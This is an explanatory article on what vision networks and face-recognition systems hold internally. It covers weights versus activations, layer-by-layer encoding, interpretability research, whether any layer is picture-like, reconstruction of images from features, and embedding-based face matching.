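# Do vision networks and facial-recognition systems represent images internally?

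## What happens to a picture inside a vision network?

A vision network is a computer program that takes in a digital picture as numbers and calculates other numbers from it. Its designers choose the general layout of the calculation, but they do not write the rules for telling a cat from a car. An automatic procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its outputs on example pictures are close to the right answers. Companies use vision networks for image search, photo labelling and self-driving cars. A face network is a specialised vision network that turns a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A facial-recognition system compares two embeddings to estimate whether two photographs show the same person.

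People often ask whether a facial-recognition system has a picture of them inside it. This is partly an engineering question about what the numbers inside the system are and how much of a photograph someone could recover from them. It is also partly a philosophical question, because it is far from obvious when a number in a machine represents anything outside the machine. To answer either question, we need to know which numbers the system contains and where they are.

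### Pixels, units and weights

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Face networks commonly work on a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 numbers. *MobileFaceNets* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which presents a design for face networks small enough to run on a phone, describes the usual preparation. Software finds the face and five landmarks on it, then shifts, turns and scales the picture so that the landmarks line up. It then subtracts 127.5 from every number and divides by 128, so that they all fall between about −1 and 1.

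The network itself consists of units in layers. A unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function. A popular choice of function replaces every negative sum with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 1 and −1, and no constant. If the left pixel is 0.8 and the right one is 0.3, the activation is 0.5. If the pixels are swapped, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is 0. The unit responds to a drop in brightness from left to right. It gives 0 for every pair in which the right pixel is at least as bright as the left, so nobody can tell from a 0 which pair went in.

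Most confusion about what a network "contains" comes from mixing up weights and activations. After training, the weights stay the same from one picture to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each picture and overwrite the previous ones. To move a network to another computer, an engineer copies a file of weights. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a training method that many later face networks borrowed, gives the size of this file as 250 megabytes for its larger network. *Face Transformer for Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2021) lists 65.1 million weights for a network of that type, so each weight takes about four bytes. The network Chen and colleagues designed for phones has 0.99 million weights and takes up 4 megabytes. At four bytes per number, a 512-number embedding takes up two kilobytes.

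### Training

Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs are useless. Training needs examples with known answers and a formula that measures how wrong an output is. Deng and colleagues used 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, each labelled with the person's identity. They added a temporary last layer after the embedding, with 512 weights for each person that serve as that person's reference direction. The network compares a photograph's embedding with all 85,000 directions and turns the comparisons into probabilities. Leaving aside the refinement that ArcFace is named for, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right person. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.01.

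The training procedure then carries the error signal from the output back through the layers to the first, and uses it to adjust the weights at each layer, as the philosopher Buckner explains in *Deep Learning*. Each weight changes slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Deng and colleagues did this 180,000 times with 512 photographs at a time, so each photograph went through the network about sixteen times. Over a training run, the angle between an embedding and the right person's reference direction fell from around 90 degrees, with random weights, to around 30.

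They then threw away the last layer, along with the reference directions for all 85,000 people. The finished network has no list of names in it and is meant for people who do not appear in the training set. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a face network as a function that turns face images of such people into points on a sphere, with pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people far apart.

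### One picture, layer by layer

Most face networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The result is a feature map, a grid of activations that records where the kernel's pattern appears in the picture. Buckner gives the example of a kernel that detects vertical lines. When it slides over a whole photograph, it produces a grid that shows the vertical lines and little else. The next layer applies its own kernels to these grids and can detect angles among the lines.

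The first layer in Chen and colleagues' network has 64 kernels of 3 by 3 pixels. Each covers three colours, so it has 27 weights, which makes 1,728 for the whole set. The kernels move two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width of the grid. Further layers halve it again:

| Stage | Grid | Numbers at each position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared photograph | 112 × 112 | 3 | 37,632 |
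| After the first layer | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 |
| After the second halving | 28 × 28 | 64 | 50,176 |
| After the third halving | 14 × 14 | 128 | 25,088 |
| After the fourth halving | 7 × 7 | 128 | 6,272 |
| Last grid | 7 × 7 | 512 | 25,088 |
| After summing over the grid | 1 × 1 | 512 | 512 |
| Embedding | 1 × 1 | 128 | 128 |

The total rises more than fivefold before it falls. The increase adds no information, because the network calculates all 200,704 activations from the same 37,632 numbers. Near the end, the network multiplies the 49 activations in each of the last 512 feature maps by 49 weights and adds up the products. After that, no number belongs to a particular place in the photograph. Chen and colleagues reduce the 512 sums to 128 numbers to save space, while the ArcFace networks stop at 512.

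A vision transformer handles the same photograph differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut a picture into square patches and treat the patches as a language model treats words. Zhong and Deng tried this on faces. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, a 112 by 112 crop gives 196 patches of 192 numbers each, and the network converts each patch into a list of 512 numbers with a marker for its position. It adds an extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch. That makes 197 lists, or 100,864 numbers, and the count stays the same through all 20 layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention calculates how much each list should draw on the others and mixes them in those proportions. The network calculates the proportions afresh for each picture, so they are activations. At the end, Zhong and Deng keep only the 512 numbers of the class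 token as the embedding. Other face transformers join the outputs for all the patches and compress those instead, according to You and colleagues.

A convolutional network passes on grids that shrink, while a transformer passes on a set of lists that stays the same size. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) draws the same contrast. The early layers of a convolutional network can combine only neighbouring pixels, but Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* that the lowest layers of a transformer already mix nearby and distant parts of the picture. They also found that a transformer's layers resemble one another more than a convolutional network's do, and that its last layer preserves the position of each patch much better than the last layer of a comparable convolutional network.

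For face recognition, the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network seems to matter less than the number of training images. When Zhong and Deng trained both on about half a million images, the transformer scored 97.32% on a standard face-matching test and the convolutional network scored 99.55%. With 5.3 million images, they scored 99.83% and 99.82%, respectively. Convolutional networks still dominated face recognition in 2025, according to You and colleagues.

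### Why different pictures end up in the same place

Whichever design is used, the network takes in 37,632 numbers and puts out perhaps 512. Each number in the photograph has 256 possible values, so there are 2^301,056 possible photographs of this size. An embedding of 512 numbers with 32 bits each can take at most 2^16,384 values. On average, then, at least 2^284,672 possible photographs share each possible embedding, a number with more than 85,000 digits. Using more bits for each number in the embedding would not prevent this overlap, because no continuous function can map 37,632 dimensions to 512 without sending some different inputs to the same output.

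The count alone doesn't show that a network merges realistic pictures, because nearly all of those possible photographs are coloured static. A network could in principle merge vast amounts of static while keeping every realistic face distinct. But face networks are trained to merge realistic pictures too. The training error falls when two photographs of the same woman, in different light and with different haircuts, get almost the same embedding.

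Training can also make a network treat different pictures as the same when nobody intended it to. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that they could run backwards exactly, for classifying ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its final layer holds 1,000 category scores and many other numbers that aren't used for classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a picture. The result looked like the second photograph but got exactly the same scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones, and a search by trial and adjustment produced approximately the same failure in a standard convolutional network. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the error formula,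 which doesn't reward a network for preserving more information than it needs to get the label right.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked at where in a network the merging happens. They picked a layer, started from random noise, and adjusted the pixels, with the weights fixed, until the activations at that layer nearly matched those of a real photograph. People then sorted the resulting pictures into 16 categories. Pictures matched at an early layer were close to the original. People did little better than guessing on pictures matched at the latest layers, many of which looked like noise, although the networks classified them just as they classified the originals. Later layers can add to the merging but can't undo it, because once two pictures give identical activations at one layer,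 every later layer treats them identically.

Both experiments used networks that sort objects into categories. A face network must distinguish two men whom an object classifier would both label "person", so it has to preserve finer detail, and the amount of loss in these experiments does not apply to it. Finding out how much of a face survives in an embedding requires measurements on face networks.

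### Three places to look for a picture

Someone who asks whether a facial-recognition system holds a picture of her could mean a photograph stored alongside the network, something in the network's weights, or something in its activations, and each possibility needs a separate answer.

The operator of a facial-recognition system may keep the original photographs on file, for instance so that a human can check a match, and those are pictures in the ordinary sense. If the operator deleted them all, the system could still compare new photographs with its saved embeddings, which engineers call templates.

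Using a finished network doesn't change its weights, so they contain nothing from photographs of someone who wasn't in the training set, however often a camera has caught her since. For people who were in the training set, the size of the weights sets a rough limit on what can be stored. The 5.8 million crops that Deng and colleagues used would fill about 218 gigabytes uncompressed. The weights fill 250 megabytes, an average of 43 bytes per photograph, so they can't hold the whole collection pixel for pixel. A few photographs could still take up far more than the average, and only experiments can show whether any do. Buckner cites work showing that deep networks can memorise the labels of very large training sets, even when the pictures are pure noise, but matching a picture with its label takes much less information than reproducing the picture.

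That leaves the activations, which in the early layers may well preserve most of the photograph but last only until the network processes the next one, unless somebody saves them. The activations that a facial-recognition system saves are the embedding. An operator can therefore truthfully say that it keeps no photographs, but that doesn't settle whether someone could rebuild a recognisable face from the numbers it does keep.

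So far the question has been whether a network contains a picture, or enough information to make one. A philosopher may instead ask whether anything in the network is *about* something, in the way that the name "Anna" on a guest list is about Anna, even though it looks nothing like her and no one could draw her from it. Anyone can work out a tree's age from its rings, yet few people would say that a tree with a missing ring had made a mistake about how old it was. Whether a face can be recovered from an embedding therefore does not settle whether the embedding is about the face. The field's terminology does not settle it either, because Torralba, Isola and Freeman's *Foundations of Computer Vision* calls every layer of activations a representation of the data, and in that sense any vision network represents pictures simply by processing them.

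## What do the layers of a vision network encode, and is any of it picture-like?

Anyone with a vision network's weights can calculate every activation exactly, but the calculation involves so many weights that it doesn't explain what an activation of 3.2 in the ninth layer has to do with the picture. So researchers have mostly fed the network pictures and recorded which units respond. In a convolutional network, they usually treat a whole feature map as one unit, since the same kernel computes every number in it.

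### Finding out what a unit responds to

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. If the top hundred all show dogs, the unit may detect dogs, but if the dogs are all standing on grass, it may detect grass instead.

A researcher can get around this by generating an image. She starts from noise and adjusts the pixels, as Feather and colleagues did, but her goal is to raise the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) applied this technique to all the feature maps of a network trained on ImageNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, point out that everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation. The image is therefore evidence about what causes the unit to respond, and not only about what tends to appear alongside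 that cause in photographs.

Räz (2023) explains in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that an unrestricted search for a made-to-order picture can end in patterns that excite the unit but look like nothing in particular. To avoid this, researchers add rules that favour natural-looking pictures, but the rules can introduce things the unit has no special response to. One optimised picture also shows only an extreme case, whereas a collection of photographs lets the researcher check what excites the unit weakly or moderately.

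Both methods rely on a person to look at pictures and name what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated that step. They used photographs in which people had already outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, their program marks the places in the photographs where the activation is highest and compares the marked region with each labelled region. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two regions cover:

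IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region

IoU is short for "intersection over union". Two identical regions score 1. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 46 pixels score 46/154, or about 0.30.

Network dissection revealed concepts that weren't in the training labels. In Räz's example, a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars developed a unit that matched airplanes. Bau and colleagues also checked whether the matches were an accident of having many units to choose from. They replaced the units with rotated mixtures of the same units, which carry the same information, and found fewer matches, which suggests that the original matches were not an accident. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, reached the same conclusion. Retraining can change what a unit matches. The project page for *Network Dissection*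 shows a unit that matched dogs in an object classifier and waterfalls after the network was retrained on scenes.

A good match also doesn't show which property the unit responds to. Räz notes that the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an airplane. Similarly, *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes that a brain cell that responds to a bright strip next to a dark one could equally well represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture.

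### From colours and curves to objects

The best-understood units in any vision network are probably the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Olah and colleagues describe a family of units in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When the researchers slowly rotated a photograph that activated one of these units, its activation fell and the next unit's rose.

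Olah and colleagues could also see how the network builds these detectors. A grid of 5 by 5 weights connects each one to a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. The positive weights form a curve, so the later unit responds when the earlier one finds short pieces of curve at the right places along that curve. Units for circles and spirals then take input from the curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used this account to set all the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, which would not have been possible from knowing only that the units respond to curvy photographs. The handmade units responded to test curves in much the same way as the learned ones.

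Deeper layers build object detectors in the same way. Olah and colleagues found a car unit that responds to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. They also traced two parallel sets of units for dog heads, one for those facing left and one for those facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to both. This arrangement is more specific than a response to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout.

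Transformers didn't have to begin with small local patterns, because even their lowest layers can mix distant parts of a picture. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 units, that had learned in different ways. One learned from labelled pictures, one (CLIP) from pictures with captions, one by filling in missing parts of pictures, and one (DINOv2) from 142 million pictures without labels. The researchers ran about 113,000 pictures through each network and used an automatic method to label each unit with one of the 20,000 most common English words.

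All four networks encoded colours in their early layers. In the first layer of the network that learned from labelled pictures, 19 units got the label "green". Colour units had almost disappeared by the last layer, where objects, animals and plants dominated. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels and late layers about twice as many. These numbers cover only the units with the clearest labels, around 320 of the 768 in each layer. An earlier user study of the labelling method found that 20 to 30 percent of units have no simple description.

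### Why one unit can respond to cats and cars

One unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a common feature and found none. When they optimised pictures to activate the unit, they got whiskers and eyes in some places and shiny car fronts in others. They call such units polysemantic.

Their explanation starts from the car unit described above. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a separate car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space, so several features share the same units.

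For example, a layer with only two activations, which may be negative, can record cars, dogs and boats by giving each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the projection of the two activations onto its direction, with negative results replaced by zero. A picture with just a car gives 1 for cars, and −0.5, which becomes 0, for dogs and boats. A picture with a car and a dog gives 0.5 for each. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together, which is true of most things a photograph could show.

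With more activations, a space can have vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another than it has dimensions. A typical face embedding has 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another. But two directions picked at random in that space are typically close to a right angle, with a cosine similarity that differs from zero by only about 0.04.

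Units can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If a layer of two units stores two features along the diagonals, both units respond to both features, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. A rotation would separate these features completely, which is impossible when a layer stores more features than it has units.

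Researchers now try to separate mixed features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activations of the network under study. It takes a list of activations e and approximates it as a weighted sum of directions:

e ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d and the list of numbers b stay fixed after training, while each z measures how strongly one direction is present in this picture. There are usually many more directions than activations. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping most of the z's at or near zero. Researchers hope that each direction still used for a given picture corresponds to something a person could name.

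Some early results with sparse autoencoders were encouraging. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder revealed curve detectors missing from the family Olah and colleagues had described, and split some polysemantic units into simpler features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features from DINOv2 performed competitively on pictures unlike the training pictures, and that others were used to steer an image generator. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that few features are active per picture, with averages of around 5 for CLIP, 8 for another encoder called I-JEPA, and 9 for DINOv2.

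But a feature can be useful without being understandable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether an observer could understand the features. They divided pictures into 16 squares and had a program describe each square in words. A language model received the descriptions for five pictures, along with a feature's activations, and had to say what the feature stood for. The language model then had to predict the feature's activations for ten other pictures, using only that explanation and the pictures' descriptions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

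Chiaburu and colleagues ran this test on 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and picture collection. The autoencoders reproduced 89 to 99 percent of the variation in the activations, but the average scores for the explanations ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. The plainest type of autoencoder was hardly sparse, with about half of its features active at once. The best score came from a type that kept fewer than 1 percent of its features active.

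The low scores don't prove that the features are meaningless, because a verbal description of a square loses a lot of what was in it. Chiaburu and colleagues had 16 people do the same task for two features, "branches" and "water", and they did somewhat worse than the language model. The people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 across 14 pictures, but with so few pictures the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Other common measures of interpretability mostly disagreed with this one and with each other. In theory, sparse autoencoders should have few active features and directions that barely overlap, but the sparser autoencoders in this test had directions that overlapped more. For now, an autoencoder's success at reproducing activations is poor evidence that it has found the features the network uses.

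### Can a network learn a concept without a unit for it?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks that much of this research rests on an assumption that has not been properly tested, namely that networks solve human tasks by acquiring human concepts and storing each one in its own unit. Freiesleben finds some support for the first part of this assumption. Engineers routinely reuse layers trained on one task for another with only a few new examples, which wouldn't work if the layers had learned only quirks of the original photographs. Simple classifiers trained on a whole layer's activations can also detect some human concepts there. But a faint pattern of noise can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, so networks evidently also rely on patterns that people ignore.

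Freiesleben rejects the second half of the story. He sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a learned concept. The part has to become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part has to remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions. A unit that responds to cats fails the second condition if the network recognises cats just as well without it.

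Freiesleben argues that the evidence from network dissection is weak on both counts. Bau and colleagues credited a unit with a concept if the IoU was at least 0.04. Two regions of 100 pixels reach that score when they share eight pixels. The best examples they showed scored about 0.30, and two regions of equal size with that score share nearly half their pixels. But even in the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of the units passed the low threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Up to 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers removed units in later work, accuracy on the class concerned fell by around 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one case.

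He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who changed the training formula to discourage units from responding to one class more than to others. This sometimes improved performance, while encouraging such specialisation reduced it. So networks can perform well without specialised units.

However, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs* (2018) found that highly selective units play an important role in classifying individual classes, even where overall accuracy hardly depends on them. Removing a unit may have little effect because the unit contributes nothing to recognizing airplanes, or because it contributes alongside dozens of others that can make up for its loss. In either case, no single unit holds the concept, so Freiesleben's main conclusion stands. His further suggestion that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference doesn't follow,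 because if the units compensate for one another, removing them all could still impair recognition.

Curve detectors come closer to meeting both conditions, since Olah and colleagues showed how later units use them. That finding doesn't justify the same conclusion about whole objects, and it gives even less reason to expect that, say, the 137th number in a face embedding stands for the length of the nose.

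### A test for picture-like format

Knowing exactly which features every layer records wouldn't tell us whether any layer records them the way a picture does. A photograph of a woman and the sentence "she has green eyes" can both convey the colour of her eyes, but they differ in format. Each half of the photograph is still a picture of half the scene, while half of the sentence doesn't describe half of the woman.

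Philosophers call a format iconic if parts of the representation stand for parts of the thing represented. Jerry Fodor called this the picture principle. In a picture, the arrangement matters too. For example, the patch that shows the left eye lies next to the patch that shows the nose. A grid of numbers in a computer's memory can also satisfy the principle, even if the chip stores neighbouring numbers far apart, as long as the program treats them as neighbours.

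The principle is related to a mathematical property called equivariance. A network E is equivariant to a change T in its input if there is a corresponding change T′ in its activations, the same one for every picture x:

E(T(x)) = T′(E(x))

In the first layer of the face network that Chen and colleagues designed for phones, the kernels move two pixels at a time, so shifting the whole photograph two pixels to the right shifts every feature map one position to the right, except at the border. If a network's activations stay exactly the same whatever the shift, the network is invariant to shifts. Training a face network to give the same woman the same embedding in different light pushes it towards invariance to light.

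If shifting a photograph produces a matching shift in a grid of activations, that is good evidence that places in the grid stand for places in the photograph. But equivariance can also involve transformations other than shifts, and then it reveals little about format. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) swapped red and blue in photographs and examined the effect on SigLIP2, an encoder that turns a picture into a grid with 768 numbers at each position. The swap corresponded closely to a single rotation or reflection of those 768 numbers, which was the same at every position and restored the original when applied twice. The features therefore change predictably with the colours, but none of the 768 numbers has to stand for red or blue alone.

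The early feature maps of a convolutional network pass the iconic test easily. In the first layer of Chen and colleagues' network, each activation depends on a 3-by-3-pixel square. Deleting the left half of every grid removes what the layer recorded about the left half of the face, apart from a narrow strip in the middle. The layer is more like a stack of 64 tracings of the same face than a photograph, because the grids record things like edges.

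Later layers of the same network are harder to judge. Each activation in the last grid depends on a large region of the photograph, and neighbouring activations depend on heavily overlapping regions, so the parts of the grid still stand for regions, but blurry ones. Depth alone doesn't cause this blurring. Allakhverdov and colleagues displayed the last-layer features of their transformer encoders as grey-scale grids, using one of the 768 numbers at each position at a time. Each grid they examined visibly resembled the original photograph.

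A final face embedding fails the test because none of its numbers corresponds to a place in the photograph. More generally, what an embedding conveys about a face doesn't depend on which number is in which position. If an engineer shuffled the 512 numbers in the same way for every embedding in the system, all the cosine similarities would stay the same, and so would every decision about who matches whom. The same would be true if she rotated the whole embedding space, which mixes all 512 numbers together. If a woman asked the operator to delete the lower half of her face, the operator could crop a stored photograph but couldn't do the same to the embedding, because no particular numbers in it represent that half.

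### The argument over mental images

Psychologists have long argued about whether any mental representations are picture-like. In the 1970s, Stephen Kosslyn asked volunteers to memorise a map of an imaginary island, picture it with their eyes closed, and move their attention from one landmark to another. They took longer when the landmarks were farther apart on the map. Kosslyn concluded that a mental image is spread out in something that works like a grid, and that attention has to move across it.

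Zenon Pylyshyn disagreed. He argued that people know it takes longer to look across a greater distance, and they reproduce the delay when asked to imagine looking. They could do this even if they represented the island as a structured description. He also objected to the comparison with a grid in a computer's memory, because a program can jump from any cell to any other in one step. In his view, Kosslyn's theory predicts slower travel over longer distances only because Kosslyn added a rule that attention must pass through the cells in between, so the result is explained by that rule rather than by the grid.

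Pylyshyn's objection is useful for vision networks because anyone can inspect their rules. In a convolutional network, a 3-by-3 kernel combines only neighbouring positions. If someone shuffled the positions in a feature map, the next layer would produce nonsense. The network's operations therefore treat the grid as a space.

In a standard vision transformer, unlike a convolutional network, the order of the patch lists makes no difference once each list has its position marker. If all 196 lists were shuffled between two layers, each would go through the same calculations and the final class token would be the same. Each list still more or less stands for a part of the scene, so the lists meet Fodor's condition. But a list records its location as a coordinate label does, not by its place among the other lists. If a picture must have a spatial layout that the system uses, convolutional feature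 maps are picture-like, and a transformer's lists are picture-like only in a weaker sense.

The format matters because it determines what the next stage can compute easily. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but not in a form that a simple mechanism can read off. In an early feature map, the values at one location are enough to check for an edge beside the left eye, but deciding whether two photographs show the same man takes many more layers. Two embeddings can be compared for identity with one short calculation, but they have no location where the edge could be checked.

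### Rebuilding pictures from activations

One way to find out what information a layer keeps is to try to reconstruct the picture from its activations, which engineers call inversion. Allakhverdov and colleagues trace two approaches to work on convolutional networks in the mid-2010s. Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted the pixels of a picture step by step until its activations matched those of the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations into pictures in a single pass, which was much faster and gave better pictures.

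Matching activations produces one of the many images that give the same activations in that layer, and it may look like noise, as Feather and colleagues found for late layers. A decoder instead estimates the original image, using what it learned from its training photographs. If training penalises the squared error at each pixel, the best estimate is the average of all the photographs that fit the activations, so details that the activations don't determine come out blurred. A decoder trained to produce realistic pictures fills in those details with something plausible, so a sharp reconstruction doesn't prove that the details were in the activations.

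Allakhverdov and colleagues trained decoders of the blurring kind on 115,000 photographs. They focused on two encoders with the same design, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP learned only to match pictures with captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, to predict hidden parts of a picture from the rest, and to give consistent outputs for different views. SigLIP2's features produced better reconstructions than SigLIP's at all four picture sizes tested. Reconstructions were also better for larger pictures, which give the encoder a finer grid. The researchers measured quality by comparing an encoder's outputs for the original and the reconstruction, so they could have missed details to which that encoder is insensitive.

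For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, SigLIP2 produces a 14 by 14 grid with 768 numbers at each position. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture itself contains. Unlike a face network's embedding, these features don't have to lose information for lack of space, so any loss comes from the encoder's training and design.

Results from other encoders vary a good deal with the method. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed pictures layer by layer from the features of a large DINOv2 network, both before and after disturbing the features by increasing amounts. The same procedure was unstable with a CLIP network and often produced a single flat colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues used a trained decoder to rebuild pictures from the features of a smaller CLIP model, so the failure may reflect only the method and doesn't show that CLIP had discarded the picture.

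*Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) used an image generator to rebuild pictures from DINOv2 features. Two versions scored 16.86 and 14.33 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, which corresponds to typical errors of about 37 and 49 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. On a second measure, for which 1 means identical structure, they scored 0.48 and 0.44. The paper describes the local information in the features as very good. Judging by these scores, the rebuilt pictures seem to have roughly the right things in the right places but to be far from exact copies.

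All of these reconstructions start from features laid out on a grid. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reports reconstructions made without one. Some versions of DINOv2 have registers, four extra lists of numbers that don't belong to any patch. In the version tested, the registers hold 3,072 numbers in total. A decoder given only these numbers produced pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which consist of 196,608 numbers. The published examples, which include an aircraft wing, a terrier and an overcast waterfront, were chosen after the results were known, so they don't show how well the method does on average. But the examples show that the registers hold enough information about some photographs for a decoder to draw a version of the scene.

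This matters for the question of format because no part of a register stands for a particular part of the scene. A picture can be rebuilt from something that isn't picture-like, just as a police artist can draw a face from a witness's description. So a good likeness rebuilt from a face embedding doesn't show that the embedding was a picture. And although the embedding fails the iconic test, someone may still be able to reconstruct the face from it.

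### Networks that do make pictures

Some networks produce actual pictures as intermediate steps. Many image generators start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step. If the generator works directly on pixels, its state after any step is a grid of coloured dots that a screen could display. Halfway through, the grid is a noisy version of the final picture, and its top left corner will become the top left corner of the result.

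Even a generator of this sort has other activations that are not pictures in the ordinary sense. The generators in *Dino Forcing Flow Models* predict DINOv2 features while they remove the noise, and they use these features to improve the picture. The predicted features already separate the object from its background while the picture is still unclear.

Some experimental systems also draw pictures as they reason. In a maze, for example, such a system can draw its position after each move and use the drawing as input for the next move. If researchers altered the drawing and the next move changed accordingly, they would know that the system was using it. Pylyshyn found this kind of evidence missing for people. An ordinary facial-recognition system doesn't draw pictures and take them back in as input.

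## How does a facial-recognition system decide that two photographs show the same person?

A facial-recognition system calculates how similar the embeddings of two photographs are and decides that they show the same person if the similarity reaches a threshold that the vendor or operator has set. The choice of threshold has a large effect on how often the system matches photographs of different people and how often it fails to match photographs of the same person.

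### From the camera to the template

Suppose an office uses facial recognition to let its staff in. On her first day, a new employee stands in front of a camera. Software finds and aligns her face, the face network computes an embedding, and the system saves it in its database as her template. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space of a Generator*, call this stage enrolment. The next morning, the system computes an embedding from a new picture in the same way and compares it with the templates in the database.

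*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) described a Google system that shifted and scaled each face but didn't turn it upright, so the network had to learn to handle tilted heads. This was feasible because the system had between 100 and 200 million training pictures of about 8 million people. A template can combine several photographs. When Deng and colleagues had many pictures or a video of a person, they averaged the embeddings of all the pictures or frames, so the resulting template didn't correspond to any one photograph.

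### One person or a whole database

If the employee taps her name badge, the system only has to compare her new embedding with her own template. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one comparison. In identification, or one-to-many search, she walks up to the door without tapping a badge, and the system has to determine which of the enrolled people she is, if any.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests facial-recognition software that developers submit. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises how errors differ between groups of people, describes a simple way to search a database of N people by making N one-to-one comparisons and sorting the results. Some products search in other ways, so their errors in one-to-many searches can't be worked out from their errors in one-to-one comparisons.

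In some searches, a person makes the final decision. NIST (2021) distinguishes identification, which uses a threshold, from investigation, which sets the threshold to zero. In an investigation, the system lists the most similar people in the database, however weak the resemblance, and a detective or clerk reviews them. The person at the top of the list may only be the closest match among people who have no connection to the case.

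NIST notes that besides the templates, a database usually holds a name or number for each person and sometimes other details about the photograph. Many operators also keep the photographs, which police forces and passport offices have anyway. The quality of these reference photographs is critical to accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRVT Quality Assessment report seeks to improve face biometrics performance*.

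The photographs let a human check a match, and they also let the operator replace the network. Embeddings from two separately trained networks can't normally be compared, because each network arranges its embedding space differently. Schroff and colleagues needed a special training formula to make two networks compatible. An operator that has deleted its photographs would therefore have to enrol everyone again after an ordinary upgrade, or find a way to convert the old templates.

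### Similarity as an angle

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, describe face identification as a decision based on cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b with n numbers each, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two embeddings. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1 first, so the denominator is 1 and only the sum of products is left.

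Take three embeddings with three numbers each, all of length 1:

- first photograph: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- second photograph: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- third photograph: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The similarity of the first and second is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. The similarity of the first and third is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36, or about 69 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would report that the first two photographs show the same person and that the third shows someone else.

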